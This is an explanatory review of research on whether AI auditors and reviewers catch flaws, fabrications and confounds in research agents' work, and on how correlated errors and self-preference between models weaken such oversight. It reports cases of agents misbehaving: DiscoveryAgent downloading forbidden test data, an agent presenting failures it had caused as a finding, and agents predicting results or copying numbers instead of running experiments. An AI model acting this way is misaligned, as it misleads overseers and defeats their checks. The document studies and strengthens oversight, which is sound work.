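After looking for four flaws in The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect them in the agents' projects. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and labelled them by hand. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the agents' own work, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, for example, they changed the code to include the test set in the training set and edited the logs to match.

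The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked for one flaw at a time using a list of signs to look for, and answered yes or no. It judged the projects once from the paper alone and once from the paper, code and logs.

| Flaw | Recall, paper only | False alarms, paper only | F1, paper only | Recall, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs | F1, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
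| Inappropriate benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 0.61 | 87% | 42% | 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 0.46 | 83% | 22% | 0.81 |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 0.45 | 76% | 29% | 0.74 |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 0.41 | 67% | 27% | 0.69 |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 0.48 | 78% | 30% | 0.75 |

The auditor flagged flawed and sound projects at nearly the same rate when it saw only the paper, so a flag was almost no evidence of a flaw. With the code and logs, a flag multiplied the odds of a flaw by 2.6, so if 20% of projects were flawed, about 40% of its flags would be correct.

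The F1 scores understate the improvement. Flagging every project would score 0.67 here, above the 0.48 from the paper alone and not far below the 0.75 with all the files.

The extra files helped most with leakage, probably because the code shows how the agent split the data. They helped less with the choice of benchmarks, where the auditor still flagged 42% of the sound projects. The files show which datasets the agent picked and which it passed over, but someone still has to decide whether the choice was reasonable.

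Post-hoc selection had the lowest recall, even though the auditor received the code and logs of every attempt. The prompt for this flaw, as printed in the paper, ends with a question about data leakage, which is a different flaw. If the auditor received that question, correcting the prompt might raise recall.

Luo and colleagues supplied the code and logs together, so we can't tell from their table which mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model by 2025 standards, and current models would probably score higher.

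### Checking 50 claims against the record

Queen and colleagues ran a similar test in November 2026 with newer models. Their research agent, DiscoveryAgent, saves its full state after every step, along with a readable summary and each version of its code. An audit agent, a separate language model with tools, can search this record and answer questions about it.

DiscoveryAgent had built a program that classifies stars whose brightness varies. The researchers took 50 claims from its final report and had Claude models rewrite 25 of them to be false. In each, the models changed a number or a sample size, deleted a caveat, misdescribed the method or added a validation that never took place. The researchers did this five times with different sets of 25. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

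GPT-5.6 Sol got an F1 of 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. The second score is far below the 0.67 it would have got by calling every claim misrepresented. It could score this low without usually being wrong, because only the label "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and an auditor that can't check a claim may sensibly answer "uncertain". If its flags were at least as accurate as guesses, an F1 of 0.268 means it flagged fewer than a fifth of the false claims.

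So a current model given a good record of the experiment can catch almost every false statement in a report. The test did not cover whether the true statements described a sound experiment, and Queen and colleagues note that it does not measure scientific correctness.

### Evidence that is hard to find

The same auditor was less accurate on the records of two other systems that had worked on the star problem. Kosmos, another AI research system, left 50 packages of notebooks, transcripts and output files, while a general coding agent left everything in one large working folder. Smaller auditor models lost even more accuracy on these records.

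The evidence against the false claims was usually available, but the auditor had trouble finding it or recognising which version applied. One altered claim about Kosmos's data put coverage in one colour band at 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true figure was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. In the coding agent's folder, several summaries mixed scores from different versions of the model, and two of nine audits missed inflated scores for the rare types of star.

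In the most worrying miss, the coding agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The agent warned about this in its report, but the researchers deleted the warning, and none of three audits noticed. The evidence was spread over several experiments, and no single file connected them. An auditor that checks one claim at a time can miss flaws that appear only when it compares several runs, such as unequal tuning.

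The three systems' reports contained different claims, so the tests weren't identical. When the researchers compared errors of similar difficulty, the auditor still found more of the errors in DiscoveryAgent's report. But the researchers had designed DiscoveryAgent's record for audit agents to search, so the lower scores are probably a better guide for an ordinary project folder.

### People with an audit agent

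Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help human reviewers. They generated a paper from one of DiscoveryAgent's runs on a different task, predicting how mutations affect proteins, and inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or logs. They left out errors that were easy to spot. Eight people, randomly assigned to two groups of four, each had an hour to find errors.

| | Paper and code only | Paper, code, full record and audit agent |
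|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but the comparison is confounded. The second group had both a fuller record and a language model to search it, while the researchers barred the first group from using any AI tools. A third group with an AI assistant and only the code would show how much the record contributed. Each group also had only four people. Even with the audit agent, each person found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Findings that matched no planted error may be false alarms or real mistakes that nobody planted.

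Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI help gave people no measurable advantage in verifying empirical research, and that people who had it tended to detect fewer major errors. Their conclusion is about general-purpose models, whereas Queen and colleagues gave people a tool attached to a searchable record, so both results could hold.

An audit agent also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded forbidden test data during work on the protein model. The auditor noticed that the model relied on saved predictions, traced them to the download, and identified the round of research in which it had happened. The researchers blocked the source of the data and restarted the agent from its saved state at the end of round five. Later audits found no further access to the data.

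Someone reading only a paper about the first run would have seen a good score with no sign of where it came from. The record also let the researchers keep the five rounds of work from before the leak.

### Matching, recalculating and rerunning

A simple script can do part of an auditor's job, such as checking whether a reported accuracy of 74.0% matches the number in the log. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, compared this kind of check with a language model and with rerunning the code.

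The study began with 74 programs that correctly solve small scientific problems. For each one, Dong built a clean package and a faulty one, each with the program, its inputs, a log, a results file and a short report that gives the source of every number. In 49 of the faulty packages, the files contradicted each other, for example because two digits in the report were swapped. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

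The mechanical check flagged all 49 contradictions and no clean packages. It missed all 25 consistent fabrications because it only tests whether the files agree.

GPT-5.6 Terra read each package four times, and Dong counted a flag if the model objected in any reading. It flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the report gave the difference between two probability distributions as 1000, and the model calculated that it should be 1. Two of the 23 flags rested on wrong calculations, so the model found the real fault in 21. Its score on the 49 contradictions is not very informative, because its prompt included the results of the mechanical check.

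Rerunning the programs exposed 70 of the 74 faults. In the other four, the correct answer was so close to zero that the wrong answer fell within the allowed rounding error.

The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. Dong read these flags and found that eight were right. Some of the "clean" reports named the wrong file as the source of the program's inputs, and others gave the wrong unit. The other four flags were mistakes, including one about a syntax error that didn't exist. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have tripled the model's measured false-alarm rate.

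These programs were small enough for a model to work out their output without running them, but no model can calculate an image classifier's test accuracy by reading the training code. If an agent wrote an invented accuracy of 74.0% in its log, results file and paper, a reviewer would probably have to rerun the training to find out.

### Faults in the data

The data can also be wrong even when the code and the reported numbers are correct. Dong planted seven kinds of fault in small tables of physical measurements, each with a description of its columns. A program written from these descriptions checked for problems such as duplicated rows and values outside the stated range. It caught 92 of 140 faulty tables and flagged none of 140 clean ones. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 65 and flagged four clean ones, and together the two caught 112 faulty tables.

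The model was most useful for finding faults that require some understanding of what the columns mean. In one table, the radii of three atoms had a range of 135 picometres, but their mean was given as 1.6. The model flagged this as impossible, and the cause was that Dong had converted a value to a different unit. The model caught nine such cases of mixed units that the program had missed, and nine cases of swapped columns.

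The program easily caught the 20 tables with duplicated rows, but the model found none of them. Neither found any of the 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the outcome among 30% of the rows. Each value is plausible by itself, but the shuffling weakens the relationship an analysis would try to measure. An auditor might detect it by fitting a statistical model to the data and looking for rows that don't fit, which requires a calculation over the whole table.

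### Numbers that reproduce from the wrong code

A successful rerun confirms the number but not the paper's explanation for it. *Beyond the Text* tested this on 96 code repositories by research agents, 28 of which did not match their papers. Its auditor, ReAgent, lists each paper's claims, finds the code for each claim and reruns the experiments.

Rerunning the experiments reproduced the reported scores in 33 of the 96 repositories. In eight of these, the code still did not support the paper's claims. A reviewer who only reran the experiments would have approved all eight, while ReAgent caught seven by reading the code. In one of the 96 repositories, the paper attributed its lower error to one way of adding information to the model, but the code used another. A reader who adopted the method described in the paper would be using one that the agent never tested.

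The way the auditor searches matters as much as the model it uses. The study compared ReAgent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with a version of Luo and colleagues' auditor, all running on GPT-5.4. The published percentages imply these counts for the comparison of papers with code:

| Auditor | Mismatched repositories flagged | Consistent repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 |
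| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 |
| Adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 |

The adapted auditor flagged nearly everything, but Luo and colleagues designed the original to find other flaws, so this isn't a fair test of their work. Codex had the same paper, code and computing environment as ReAgent, yet it raised about three times as many false alarms. ReAgent's advantage probably comes from checking one specific claim at a time against the code responsible for it.

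A failed rerun doesn't prove a paper is wrong. In one repository, the score came out lower than reported because a file that should have held the trained model was a web page. ReAgent recorded this as a blocked test instead of a mismatch. In another case, Codex ran a simplified version of an experiment to save computing power and concluded that it could not verify the result. ReAgent then reproduced that result in full. Many projects can't be tested at all. The 96 repositories came from a collection of 188, and the researchers excluded the other 92, mostly because data or trained models were missing.

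An auditor can also recompute scores from saved outputs, which takes much less compute than repeating the training. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used such an auditor to grade agents that tried to reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, treated each agent's report as unverified and traced its numbers to the runs that produced them. When the logs were inconclusive, it wrote its own scripts to recalculate the scores. Agents got no credit for numbers they had copied from the original paper or typed into the code.

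Three people graded 396 of the same runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor agreed with them on which results the agents had reproduced, with an F1 of 0.82. This is a better result than Luo and colleagues' 0.75, both because the F1 is higher and because passing every run would probably score poorly here. The auditor counted just 73 of the attempts as successful, and if the human graders passed a similar share, passing every run would give an F1 of only about 0.31. But the graders and the auditor were judging whether an agent had reproduced a given number, which an agent could do perfectly for a badly designed experiment.

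Real papers may be harder to check than these scores suggest. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected real mismatches between papers and their code, and Dong reports that the best models found only 46.7% of them.

### False alarms over correct code

Access to the code also gives a reviewer more to criticise. In a study by Chelate and Heuer (2026), which Dong summarises, AI reviewers found nearly all the flaws planted in statistical scripts but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts. At the 50% rate, a flag would only double the odds that a script is flawed, even if the reviewer caught every flaw.

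Dong found that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on how the task is described. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed, without test results, programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the model sometimes faulted a program for not solving all of it. A second prompt named the single step as the task.

| Task description and number of readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | A flag multiplies the odds of a defect by |
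|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| One step, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| One step, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 3.1 |

A program read eight times counted as flagged if any reading found a serious fault. The extra readings raised recall by 11 points but nearly doubled the false alarms, so each flag became less informative.

Some of the objections counted as false alarms may be correct. The labels came from a benchmark's tests. An expert review that Dong cites found that some of those tests reject correct programs and some of the instructions contradict themselves. An auditor can also object to a real problem that the tests don't cover.

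### Why an accurate log is not enough

Each planted error in the reporting tests contradicted a fact somewhere in the files, and the auditor had to find that fact. A confound may leave no such contradiction. *Beyond the Text* acknowledges that a repository can match its paper in every detail and still contain a badly designed experiment.

The instructions may not help the reviewer either. In another of Dong's experiments, several models reviewed 110 programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. No review caught the failures in 57 of them. Two models later judged that the written instructions did not settle the correct output in 44 of those 57. One of these two models had also run the study, so the exact share is uncertain. But research plans have similar gaps. If the plan says nothing about tuning the baseline, an agent that tries only one learning rate has not violated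 it.

DiscoveryAgent's work includes a real confound of this kind. While studying immune cells, the agent identified genes that both influence and respond to many other genes, and reported that they were especially likely to be promising drug targets. The calculation was real and the log was accurate, but well-studied genes are more likely to appear in a database of drug targets. When Queen and colleagues repeated the analysis with audit agents and accounted for how well studied each gene was, the pattern weakened, and only the link to small-molecule drugs held up.

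No one could have settled this from the original log, because the agent had never considered the alternative explanation. Someone had to think of it and then run a new analysis. Queen and colleagues have two versions of their audit agents, one that can only read the record and one that can also run code. They used the read-only version in the test with 50 claims and the study with human reviewers, but a reanalysis like this one needs the version that can run code.

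In the tuning example, a reviewer can see from the log that the new method was tried with 20 learning rates and the baseline with one, even if the paper omits or misstates this. But the reviewer can't tell from the log why the new method scored 74.0% and the baseline 72.0%.

The next table shows roughly what different reruns would give if a single cause explained the whole gain. Each cell lists the new method's result first and the baseline's second.

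| Check | If the cause is luck | If the cause is tuning | If the cause is the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat both runs with the same random choices | 74%, 72% | 74%, 72% | 74%, 72% |
| Repeat both settings with new random choices | 72%, 72% | 74%, 72% | 74%, 72% |
| Tune both equally, then test with new random choices | 72%, 72% | 74%, 74% | 74%, 72% |

An exact rerun confirms the reported scores whatever caused them. A rerun with new random choices exposes a lucky result, but a confounded result will still appear. Only the last check separates the effect of tuning from the effect of the method, and it requires a new experiment that the agent never ran. ReAgent's rules don't allow it to change the methodology of the experiments it reruns. This keeps the audit faithful to the paper, but it also prevents the audit from adding the missing control.

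The log can help a reviewer decide whether the control is worth running, because it contains the scores of all 20 runs of the new method. If they range from 65% to 74%, the learning rate may matter a lot, and tuning it could easily add two points to the baseline. If they all lie between 73.5% and 74.0%, tuning did little for the new method. It could still do more for the baseline, because methods differ in how sensitive they are to the learning rate.

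Unequal run counts don't always make a comparison unfair. Suppose the agent took the baseline's learning rate from an earlier paper, where it had been tuned carefully on the same dataset. The log would still show 20 runs against one, but the comparison could be fair. A rule that flags unequal counts could therefore raise a false alarm. To avoid this, the reviewer has to find out where the baseline's setting came from and judge whether the earlier tuning still applies.

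## What happens when one model family both runs and reviews the experiment?

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share much of their training. A reviewer from the same family as the agent probably misses some flaws that an independent reviewer would catch, but nobody has measured how many of these flaws are confounds. Switching to another developer's model may help less than expected, because leading models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

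*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra introduced a confound while evaluating other models. The agent set the models' token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own setting had caused them.

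### Three ways to miss the same flaw

Suppose another copy of GPT-6 Astra had reviewed this experiment and approved it. The two copies may have shared a gap in knowledge. If GPT-6 Astra underestimates how many tokens the tested models need, so does its copy, and both will accept a token budget that is too small. Shared conventions have the same effect. A model that accepts trying only one learning rate for the baseline will plan such a comparison as an agent and approve it as a reviewer.

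Another possible reason is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate output from itself or its family above equally good work by others. The copy might detect the low budget but still rate the report highly because the writing and reasoning resemble its own.

A model can also fail to correct an error in its own output that it would catch in someone else's. This is most likely when the agent checks its work in the same session, with its earlier decisions still in its context.

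Researchers can tell these mechanisms apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Mechanism | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gaps and conventions | Two models do the same tasks without seeing each other's work | They make the same mistakes |
| Self-preference | A model rates equally good work by its own family and by others | It favours its own family's work, and other reviewers don't |
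| Failure to self-correct | A model sees the same text, presented as its own or as someone else's | It corrects the error only in someone else's text |

The remedies also differ. A new session should help when a model fails to correct itself, and a reviewer from another family should remove self-preference. If the agent and the reviewer have the same gap in knowledge, neither remedy helps unless the new reviewer has information that the agent lacks.

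### What shared errors could cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent makes a certain flaw, and *m* the chance that the reviewer would miss this flaw in a typical experiment. Let *r* be the correlation between the two failures. The chance that the agent makes the flaw and the reviewer misses it is

*pm* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*m*(1 − *m*))

If the failures are independent, *r* is 0 and the chance is *pm*. The second term adds the extra cases in which both models fail. It comes from the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*m*(1 − *m*)).

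For example, if *p* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.4, the chance of an undetected flaw rises from 12% at *r* = 0 to about 23% at *r* = 0.5, though neither model has become less accurate.

This agent introduces the flaw in 30 of 100 experiments. An independent reviewer catches 18 of the 30, a recall of 60%, while the correlated reviewer catches about seven. The correlated reviewer could still score 60% on a benchmark of planted flaws, because those flaws also appear in experiments where the agent would have avoided them. Such a benchmark can therefore overstate how well a reviewer will catch its own family's mistakes.

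With these numbers, even an independent reviewer that missed three quarters of planted flaws would miss slightly fewer of the agent's flaws than the correlated reviewer. The choice of reviewer therefore depends heavily on *r*, which nobody has measured for confounds. The closest evidence comes from exam questions, forecasts and comparisons of answers.

### Do models from one developer make the same mistakes?

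Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. Their data came from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and HuggingFace (349 models), each with more than 12,000 questions.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
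| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, but the increase was small compared with the baseline agreement. On Helm, accuracy had about six times as large an effect as a shared developer. On HuggingFace, a shared developer had a slightly larger effect than accuracy, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

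These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both models were wrong and are not values of *r*. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer key, since two models that gave the correct answer would both be marked wrong wherever the key is mistaken.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look too similar. The researchers subtract the agreement expected from independent models and divide by the largest possible excess:

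(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses each model's probability for every option, so the score reflects near ties between answers. This measure also shows that the mistakes of frontier models became more similar as the models became more capable.

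Newer tests mostly suggest that having the same developer affects how much judges' errors overlap less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of judges choosing the better of two answers. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers, and the correlation among Gemini judges was 0.40. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge, one whose developer lets people download it. On a second dataset, a group of GPT, Claude and Grok judges shared more errors than a group of Gemini judges did.

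If these correlations also applied to the example above, a frontier reviewer from another developer would leave about 21% of experiments with an undetected flaw, little better than the 23% at *r* = 0.5. An open-weight reviewer could miss almost two thirds of planted flaws and still match that 21%. These estimates are rough, because the correlation between two judges may differ from the correlation between an agent and its reviewer.

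Models' errors also overlap in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, since a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

Using exactly the same model in both roles may be worse than using two models from one family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors were not clearly more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs. But on one of its four datasets, the error correlation was 0.91 between two separate answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. The gap was at least as large on two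 of the other datasets and almost the same on the third.

Adding developers doesn't remove the overlap either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine judges from seven model families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that frontier models all failed on the same question more often than their pairwise correlations predicted, even when each model came from a different developer.

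None of these tasks involved experiments. The overlap could be larger for confounds, because every developer trains on much the same machine-learning literature, which includes many comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. A reviewer from another family may have learned from the same papers that such comparisons are normal.

### Preference or shared ignorance?

When a judge has the same gaps as the model it reviews, its scores can look like self-preference. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between score and similarity of mistakes ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama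 model was more accurate.

Shared errors could explain the result without any preference for the Qwen model's style. If both models give the same wrong answer, the judge will mark it as correct. When Kim and colleagues used leading models to grade others, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. A reviewer that is weaker than the agent may therefore also object to sound work.

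Researchers need an independent measure of quality to detect self-preference. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared AI reviews of papers with human judgments in *LLM-REVal*. They took 100 human-written submissions to the ICLR conference and had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics. A DeepSeek reviewer scored all 200. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of the matched pairs and the human-written paper in 26%, with the rest tied. The reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

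Human judges leaned the other way, preferring the human paper in 57% of their judgments and the AI-written one in 33% on the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in AI scores. The disagreement is probably smaller across all the pairs, since AI scores are most likely to be wrong where they are most extreme. The researchers removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide who had written them, which may have made those papers look worse.

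Li and colleagues repeated the reviews on three topics with models from other developers:

| Reviewer | Human-written papers | Papers by DeepSeek models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

All three reviewers preferred the AI-written papers, the Gemini model more strongly than the DeepSeek model. So this was mostly a preference for AI writing in general, which a reviewer from another family would share. In another test, a model rephrased 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, and the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

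These high scores are little evidence of the quality of the experiments, because the research agent predicted its results to save time instead of running the code. The DeepSeek reviewer still accepted most of the papers. It had only the papers, so it couldn't check the results against a run.

The reviewers also gave lower scores to human-written papers whose abstracts used more words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation". If the same happens when a paper admits a flaw in its method, an agent that reports unequal tuning could get a lower score than one that doesn't mention it. Li and colleagues did not test this, and AI-written papers that used more of these words tended to get higher scores.

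Zubeldia and colleagues looked for self-preference in newer models. In their benchmark, a panel of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, counted detections. The Anthropic judge gave Claude Opus 4.7's reviews of the astrophysics papers a detection rate about three percentage points lower than the other judges did, the opposite of what we would expect if it favoured its own family. The same three reviewers also ranked highest on those papers whichever judge the researchers removed.

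The judges had a description of each planted error, so their preferences could affect the results less than if they had given an overall score. The test also can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as the one for AI-style writing in *LLM-REVal*.

### Errors in a model's own answer

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated the failure to self-correct by changing only who appeared to have made an error. A model saw the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of its own reply. In one easy example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 equals 3 when it was in the user's message but not when it was in its own reply.

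Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportional drop in a model's success rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80). The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Neither a lack of knowledge nor a preference for a writing style can explain this gap, because the models could correct the same errors, in identical text, when they came from the user.

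The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which is well behind today's models. It may be smaller in models trained to reason at length, because their training data contains far more examples of a model changing course with words such as "wait" or "but" than ordinary training data does. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot in the 14 models by an average of 89.3%.

Tsui had inserted most of these errors. When models were shown errors that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, relabelled as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. If so, knowledge gaps shared by the model that runs the experiment and the model that reviews it would be the larger problem.

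A separate reviewer that reads the agent's paper in a new session already receives it as someone else's work, so it avoids the blind spot. But Tsui's result suggests that avoiding the blind spot won't by itself expose most of the agent's own mistakes. Tsui's tests used mathematical and factual errors, so the result may not hold for flaws in experiments.

### A Claude model's code and two reviewers

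In the closest direct test, Dong compared reviewers from different developers on code written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each program is one step of a scientific problem. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed the programs with two task descriptions. Haiku also reviewed its own programs, reading each one eight times with the same two descriptions.

| Reviewer and task description | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | A flag multiplies the odds of a defect by |
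|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, whole problem | 40.7% | 27.3% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one step | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one step | 25.9% | 18.0% | 1.4 |

Haiku's recall was 46.9 points lower than Terra's with both prompts, but Haiku raised far fewer false alarms. Its flags were slightly more informative than Terra's with the whole-problem prompt and less informative with the one-step prompt.

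The reviewers differed in more than model family, so this result doesn't show that Haiku missed errors because they were its own. Haiku is one of Anthropic's small models and may be a weaker reviewer of anyone's code. It used a stricter standard for calling a fault serious. Dong also accessed Haiku through a different route, which added text to the prompt.

Another of Dong's experiments suggests that the choice of reviewer model matters a lot. Both models checked 140 clean tables of physical measurements, which neither had written. Haiku wrongly flagged 67 and Terra four. In at least 48 cases, Haiku made a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows. Shared authorship can't explain the difference in false flags, so it may not be needed to explain the difference on code either.

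### Why the result can reverse

Dong compared Terra with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reviewers of short general-purpose programs, also written by Haiku. Both reviewers graded each finding as serious or advisory. The registered analysis counted only serious findings, and a later analysis counted both kinds.

| Reviewer | Defective programs, serious findings | Correct programs, serious findings | Defective programs, any finding | Correct programs, any finding |
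|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Terra's recall is 26 points higher than Sonnet's when only serious findings count, but 25 points lower on the same reviews when all findings count. Sonnet commented on many programs but graded nearly all its findings as advisory, so it appears to catch almost nothing when only serious findings count. When all findings count, a flag multiplies the odds of a defect by about 1.8 for Terra and 1.7 for Sonnet, so neither is clearly the better reviewer.

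Sonnet could be grading Claude's code more leniently than other code, which would be a form of self-preference, or it could grade all code this mildly. Dong's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they include no code by another developer's model. Dong also didn't check whether each finding identified the real defect.

Sampling also affected this comparison. Sonnet ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, while Terra's answers varied. Eight varied readings can find more defects than eight nearly identical ones. After one reading, Terra led Sonnet by only 10.1 points in recall on serious findings. By the eighth, Terra's recall had risen by 19.3 points and Sonnet's by 3.0. Sampling may have caused much of the growth in Terra's lead, but the two models could also have differed at the same setting. On the scientific code, Haiku used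 its default sampling, so temperature 0 does not explain its low recall there.

### The comparison that is missing

No study appears to have varied both the model family that runs the experiments and the family that reviews them, on experiments with confounds. Dong varied the reviewer, but Haiku wrote all the code. A comparison is missing, as in the tuning example, where the agent never ran the baseline with 20 learning rates.

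The table shows invented recall figures for a full comparison of two families, A and B.

| | Reviewer from family A | Reviewer from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments run by family A | 30% | 60% |
| Experiments run by family B | 50% | 40% |

A study of only family A's experiments (the first row) would find that family A's reviewer has 30 points lower recall than family B's. Ten of those points arise because family B's reviewer is better in general, with an average recall of 50% against 40%. Sharing a family accounts for the other 20, since the reviewers average 35% recall on their own family's experiments and 55% on the other family's. If family A's reviewer had also been 30 points behind on family B's experiments, sharing a family would have had no effect.

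The study would also need to report false alarms for all four combinations, since a stricter standard for flagging confounds can lower recall as much as a real blind spot. To find out why a family misses its own confounds, researchers could then plant the same confounds in both families' experiments. If the gap in recall disappeared, it was probably caused by the kinds of flaws each family tends to introduce. If it remained, the reviewers would be responding to which family ran or wrote up the work.

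## Do panels of different models, or human reviewers, find what one model misses?

A panel of different models finds more problems than one model does, but fewer than its size suggests, because the models make many of the same errors. In the largest test, eight models together failed to mention between a third and almost half of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Adding people to a panel helps because they raise different points from the models and from each other. But in an older experiment, the average referee found only about three in ten of the major errors planted in a paper. None of these tests reports results for confounds separately.

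### Eight models and 1,404 submissions

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared eight AI reviewers with the recorded human judgments on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The eight models were all from different families and included Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi (Newsroom America, *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer*, 2026). The comparison covered four stages of a real conference: independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, a discussion, and a decision by an area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

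Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated with each other as human reviewers' were. The models' pooled comments still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

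After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

In a separate experiment, nine models each acted as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this gap would appear even if the AI reviews were just as good, because the real area chairs had based their decisions on the human reviews.

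An AI reviewer can also disagree with a conference's decision without being wrong. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. The 33% to 47% figure has a similar problem, because a weakness that a human reviewer raised may be trivial or wrong, and the models got no credit for real flaws that only they noticed.

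### How many independent reviewers is a panel worth?

Suppose each of *n* reviewers gives a paper its true quality plus an error, and the errors all have variance σ². If the errors are independent, their average has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the sum of the errors has *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

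σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

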